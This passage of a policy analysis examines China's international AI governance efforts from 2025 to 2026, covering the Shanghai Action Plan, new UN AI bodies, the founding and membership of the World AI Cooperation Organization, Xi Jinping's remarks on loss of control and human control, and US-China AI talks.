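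The Action Plan's wording gives the claim limited support. The plan calls for "concrete and effective actions", but most clauses state only what "we need to" do. For several of the more ambitious ideas, including the data platform, tiered management and traceability, it asks countries only to "explore" the possibility. It contains no deadline, budget or target. Wang's earlier plan, which included ten workshops, fits the name "action plan" better in that respect.

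Concordia AI welcomed the detail of the safety proposals but doubted their practical effect, because the plan was released under the conference's name rather than directly by the central government, and nobody had publicly identified a government body to carry it out. The second problem is more serious. A ministry can act on a text issued by another body, but no ministry has to find staff or money for work it hasn't been assigned. China also held a ministerial meeting at the conference with more than 30 countries and international organisations, which would have been a natural place to divide up the work, but Concordia AI reported no immediate results from it.

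Voluntary company commitments released at the safety plenary were more specific about who should act. Twenty-two Chinese companies had signed the underlying pledges, which cover safety teams, testing and model transparency, so outsiders at least know which companies to ask about their practices. Concordia AI found the companies' public accounts of those practices fairly generic.

The evidence since then is strongest for applications and open models. One example is Mazu, a Chinese early-warning system for storms, floods and other hazards. Yao's team reports that by April 2026 it was running in seven countries, including Pakistan and the Solomon Islands, with cloud-based versions in more than 40. The team also describes a Ugandan model for 31 local languages and a Singaporean model for Southeast Asian languages, both built on Qwen, the open models of the Chinese company Alibaba. These projects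 fit the plan's aims well, but it is harder to show that the plan caused them, because China unveiled Mazu at the same ceremony as the plan and Alibaba had been releasing open models for years.

There is less to report on safety. The closest match is a China-ASEAN AI Safety Network, which would link China with Southeast Asian countries to work on safety assessment, early warning of model risks, deepfake detection and emergency response. According to Yao's team, ministers agreed to "promote the launch" of the network, a commitment well short of operating it. The team concedes that some platforms and projects have yet to prove effective in operation.

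The central government became more directly involved in July 2026. The National Development and Reform Commission (China's economic planning ministry) and other departments issued a plan for international AI cooperation in eight areas, including data, computing power and open-source development, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026). This partly answered Concordia AI's objection, since named central departments now backed much of the 2025 agenda. CADE's *China releases action plan on international AI ethics governance* (2026) describes a separate plan on AI ethics, issued the same day under the guidance of the industry ministry and others.

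Xi Jinping also promised developing countries 5,000 places in AI training and seminars over five years, as Yicai's *China to provide 5,000 AI training opportunities for developing countries* (2026) reported. That is about 1,000 a year, far more than the nearly 200 representatives who had attended the Group of Friends' events by May. A place could mean a two-week course or a single seminar.

### Beside the US AI Action Plan

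The White House had published America's AI Action Plan a few days before the Shanghai conference, so commentators read it alongside the Chinese plan. Dawn's *China urges global consensus on balancing AI development, security* (2025) contrasted Li's call for consensus with a low-regulation American strategy for dominance. Geopolitechs saw common ground on innovation, infrastructure and open ecosystems, but contrasted Washington's wish to lead in setting global standards with Beijing's preference for the UN. Backer described the American plan as the work of the "merchant" and the Chinese one as the work of the "official", who expects the state to direct the market. He also noted that the Chinese plan had been in preparation for some time, which makes it unlikely that Beijing wrote it as a reply. The contrast is real, but it partly reflects the different purposes of the documents. The American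 plan set out policies for the US government, including ways to speed up innovation and construction, while the Chinese plan was an appeal to other countries. A closer Chinese counterpart is the domestic "AI Plus" policy, which promotes the use of AI throughout the economy and has much more in common with Washington's emphasis on growth.

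## The new UN bodies and the Shanghai organisation of 2026

The 2024 Shanghai Declaration called for a governance mechanism "of a global scope" with the United Nations as the main channel, but at the time the UN had no permanent body devoted to AI governance. It now has two, and China has also founded an organisation in Shanghai outside the UN system. China's leaders have begun to discuss AI safety in more specific terms than the declaration used.

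### The scientific panel and the Global Dialogue

In August 2025 the General Assembly created both UN bodies in a single resolution, which it adopted without a vote. Member states had promised them a year earlier in the Global Digital Compact.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve as individuals rather than as representatives of their governments. They review existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and effects and summarise it in a yearly report. Their mandate excludes military AI, and they may inform policy but not prescribe it. The UN's climate panel similarly assesses published research without prescribing policy.

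Choosing the panel's members was more contentious than creating the panel. The General Assembly approved the 40 names by an overwhelming vote in February 2026, over strong objections from the United States, according to LexisNexis' *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on impact of artificial intelligence* (2026). Secretary-General António Guterres called the decision "a foundational step toward global scientific understanding of AI". The American objection could limit the panel's work, because US companies build many of the most capable models and the panel will depend partly on what they choose to publish.

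The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting at which governments compare policies and hear from companies, researchers and civil society. Its co-chairs summarise the discussion, but the participants cannot adopt binding rules. In a statement to the first session, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, the South Centre (2026), an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, called on governments to carry out their existing commitments, with financing and measurable progress.

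Every UN member can take part in the Dialogue, so it can reasonably be considered the global mechanism that the declaration called for. It is weak, however, because national governments still make the decisions on safety.

### From proposal to treaty

Li Qiang proposed a world AI cooperation organisation in July 2025, Xi Jinping took up the idea at the Asia-Pacific summit in South Korea that November, and officials said in June 2026 that they were speeding up preparations (Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization*, 2026). The state broadcaster CGTN (2026) presented the plan as a response to developing countries' calls to close the digital divide. But before the signing, no country had formally announced that it would join (Stan, *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*, 2026).

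On 16 July 2026, the day before that year's conference opened, 29 countries signed the agreement to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed for China, and Guterres attended. The Chinese foreign ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes WAICO as an "independent intergovernmental international organization" that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. It is therefore not a UN agency. Unlike the declaration, the agreement is a treaty with named parties.

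China calls WAICO the world's first intergovernmental organisation on AI. The claim is fair if it refers to a separate body founded by treaty. Governments had already created the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence in 2020, but that body works through the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries.

### Members and ratification

Stan lists Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela among the founding members, along with 10 African and 12 Asian countries. According to the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026), eight more countries signed on 30 and 31 July: Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan, Vietnam, Georgia, Tanzania and Dominica.

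Neither list includes the United States, Canada or any member of the European Union, but not all the members are Chinese allies. Brazil and Indonesia are large democracies that also work closely with Western governments, and Vietnam has a long-running territorial dispute with China.

China's legislature voted to ratify the agreement on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026). Three days later, Xinhua reported, Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that China was the first country to ratify and that there were 38 founding members. The 29 original and eight later signatories total 37, so either another country had joined or officials had not counted China among the original 29.

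Guo also said WAICO was still in preparation and promised to push for its "substantive operation", focusing on practical projects and capacity building for the Global South. At the start of December 2026, the organisation had a treaty, a host city and a list of members, but had produced little work of its own.

### Organs and powers

Much less is known about how WAICO will make decisions. In August its members were still settling its leadership and governance, according to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026), a briefing from a European project that follows Chinese technical standards. The Foreign Ministry's account of the agreement does not describe an assembly, voting rules or a budget, or mention any power to inspect AI systems or penalise a member.

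The fullest public description of WAICO's tasks comes from the RCC, an association of post-Soviet communications authorities. Six of the RCC's countries are founding members of WAICO. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (RCC, 2026) lists three main functions: harmonising technical standards, making AI products work together, and supporting open-source development. WAICO's objectives also include wider access to AI and "safe, ethical, and trustworthy" systems.

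These functions would make WAICO mainly a development and standards body. It could still have influence, because if dozens of governments adopted the same specifications for AI in public services, suppliers would have a commercial reason to follow them even if they were not binding.

It is also unclear how much of China's aid will go through the organisation. Besides the 5,000 training places, Xi announced at the July conference that China would develop AI application centres with six regional groups, including the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, and help 30 countries use the Mazu weather-warning system. *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026) presents all of these as Chinese commitments and assigns none to WAICO.

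### Support or competition for the main channel

China's official position is that WAICO will strengthen the UN. Wang told Guterres in Shanghai that China's three purposes were to promote AI that benefits people, help the Global South keep pace, and support the UN "in playing its primary role in the field of AI" (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China, *Wang Yi Meets with U.N. Secretary-General António Guterres*, 2026).

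*Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian’s Regular Press Conference on July 17, 2026* (2026), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, records a question from a journalist at the Shanghai news outlet The Paper about how WAICO would relate to the UN's AI platforms. Lin replied that China was committed to governance under the UN framework, and cited China's 2024 General Assembly resolution and its support for the Global Digital Compact. He did not say which tasks would belong to which body.

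The English wording on the UN has varied. In his speech Xi asked countries to "recognize the important role" of the UN, which is weaker than "main channel". But China Daily reported that a Chinese planning official had used "main channel" a month earlier. Wang's "primary role" is also nearly as strong. The variation is too small to show that China has changed its policy.

Guterres was friendly towards WAICO in public, calling it a "natural development" of the 2023 Initiative, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). He also said that a handful of countries or companies could not govern AI, and that "every nation needs a seat at the table". WAICO's supporters can take the second remark as an endorsement, since WAICO is open to all countries, but it is also an argument for the UN, where every country already has a seat.

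According to the Chinese account of his private meeting with Wang, Guterres "fully endorses" Xi's proposals and the UN will support WAICO in playing an important role. This goes further than his public remarks, which are the safer guide because governments write such summaries to suit themselves. Neither account mentions a formal agreement between the UN and WAICO.

Other observers see WAICO as a rival channel. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026), summarising a report in the Chinese business magazine *Caixin*, described it as a push to shape technology governance outside the UN system. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) linked it to the progress of Chinese models and argued that Beijing now wants to set the rules for how people use AI as well as compete in building it.

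Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China argued in DigiChina's forum that WAICO is a bid to compete with the United States on governance and a way to move developing countries onto Chinese AI technology. She considers the offer more attractive than most because many of these countries cannot afford the leading American models and do not want to follow rules written elsewhere. But she noted that China's earlier attempts to build technology governance organisations had not been particularly successful, and said she would remain unconvinced until a broader range of countries signed.

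Schaefer's doubt still stands, although she was writing before the eight additional countries joined. They increased the membership by more than a quarter but hardly broadened it, because none is a major AI power and none, except possibly Georgia, is a close partner of Washington.

Johanna Costigan, an editor at DigiChina, thinks China's promise of inclusion will appeal to the many countries without leading AI companies, but doubts that Beijing would put diversity and equality ahead of its own political preferences. Her example is Taiwan, which is developing a language model with local data and traditional characters to reduce its dependence on Chinese technology. It is hard to imagine Beijing supporting that work as an expression of cultural diversity.

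Whether WAICO complements the UN or competes with it probably depends on the task. It could complement the UN on capacity building, where the General Assembly has asked for more help but told UN agencies to work within existing resources. The risk of competition is greater over technical standards. The 2025 Action Plan named established bodies for that work, including a UN agency, and a separate set of WAICO standards would weaken those bodies.

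There is no sign that WAICO will duplicate the UN's scientific panel. The open resistance to the panel has come from the United States.

### New language on safety

Xi addressed the conference in person for the first time on 17 July. Chen Jining, who had announced the declaration two years earlier, presided over the ceremony. The leaders of Kazakhstan, Cambodia and Thailand also spoke. They were a more senior group of foreign guests than in 2024.

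China, as host, then issued a 15-point summary, which appears in full in Jiemian's *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026). A chair's statement is the host's account of a meeting, so it does not commit the other participants.

| Subject | Shanghai Declaration, 2024 | Xi's speech, July 2026 (official summary) | Chair's Statement, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
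| Human control | Human supervision where AI helps to manage AI risks | AI "always under human control" | AI "always remains under human control" |
| Frontier models | No special rule | Not mentioned | Prudent research, guardrails and safe deployment |
| AI agents | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Limits on authority and behaviour, with tracing and risk alerts |
| Emergency response | Not mentioned | Early warning and emergency response | The same, plus global crisis management for misuse by terrorists and criminals |
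| Role of the UN | "Main channel" | "Important role" | "Central role" |

The sentence on human control brings back wording from the 2023 Initiative that the declaration had left out.

In a new point on frontier models, China warns that advances in these models could threaten critical infrastructure in finance, electricity, telecommunications and transport. It asks the world's leading AI companies to develop models prudently, build in the necessary guardrails, and guard against "systemic risks". The wording resembles that of the Bletchley Declaration, but the text does not specify which models count as frontier, what tests they must pass, or when a company should hold one back.

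China is more concrete about AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, for example by using software or making purchases. The Chair's Statement calls for agents to have clearly defined decision-making authority, limits on their behaviour, and mechanisms for tracing what they do. A regulator could turn these fairly directly into rules that require a company to list the actions an agent may take without approval and to log what the agent does.

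Participants in the smaller forums discussed harder questions. Samm Sacks, a New America researcher who attended, reported discussions of whether AI agents should have legal status and liability, whether humanoid robots need identity cards, and how agents from different countries should interact.

Yao (2026), in *New Coordinates for Global AI Governance, Read Through a Single Statement*, cites the statement's points on models, agents and infrastructure as evidence that governance is moving from principles towards "more concrete objects and stages". Yao is right about the subjects, which are much narrower than the declaration's, but less convincing about the duties, since nearly every point is worded only as something "we should" do. The statement also omits military AI and chemical and biological weapons.

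Immediately after calling for human control of AI, Xi asked countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in the field. This request fits Beijing's usual objection to American chip controls, so a government could agree with his warning about dangerous AI and still reject the request.

### What "loss of control" means

In the Chinese text of his speech, Xi also referred to "loss of control" (*shikong*), which the ministry's English summary omits. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, a German research institute, wrote in the DigiChina forum that this was Xi's first known mention of loss of control as a risk specific to AI. In January he had applied the idea to future technologies in general.

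Arcesati is not sure that Xi shares safety researchers' worry about systems that people cannot stop. "Control" in Chinese AI policy can also refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. An essay in the Party's leading theory journal, published the day before the speech, used "human control" broadly, to include preserving human judgment and power.

She also found some evidence for the narrower meaning. Xi distinguished between "inherent" and "secondary" risks, and an inherent risk could be a flaw in the model's design, such as a tendency to behave unpredictably.

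Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group gave more weight to that distinction. Chinese leaders used to mention safety briefly near the end of their speeches, she wrote, but Xi discussed it prominently in Shanghai and had raised it at a national science conference a few days earlier. She called this a "subtle but meaningful posture shift". She thinks Chinese officials saw the safety of general-purpose models as a distant problem while Chinese models lagged, and take it more seriously now that those models are close to the frontier. She left open whether the change was strategic or opportunistic.

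The two analysts disagree mainly about how much to infer from the speech. The Chair's Statement slightly supports Lu's reading, because limits on an agent's behaviour address what the system itself might do, as well as what a malicious user might do with it. But the same limits would help a government that mainly wanted to trace users and censor outputs.

Domestic regulation would be better evidence than another speech. Lu noted that China still imposes only modest requirements on the general-purpose models underlying AI products. Schaefer expects more testing of models' capabilities before release and stricter rules on what companies may publish. Arcesati pointed out that even restrictions on open models would be ambiguous, since Beijing might impose them to keep valuable technology from leaking abroad.

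### Talks between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China, which have the most capable models, have meanwhile begun talks on AI outside both the UN and WAICO. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a bilateral AI dialogue and a channel for AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Donald Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China's account repeated the phrase "always under human control", as Thorbecke (2026) reported in *The AI arms race has a new front*. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026)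 noted that neither government had put that agreement in a written statement.
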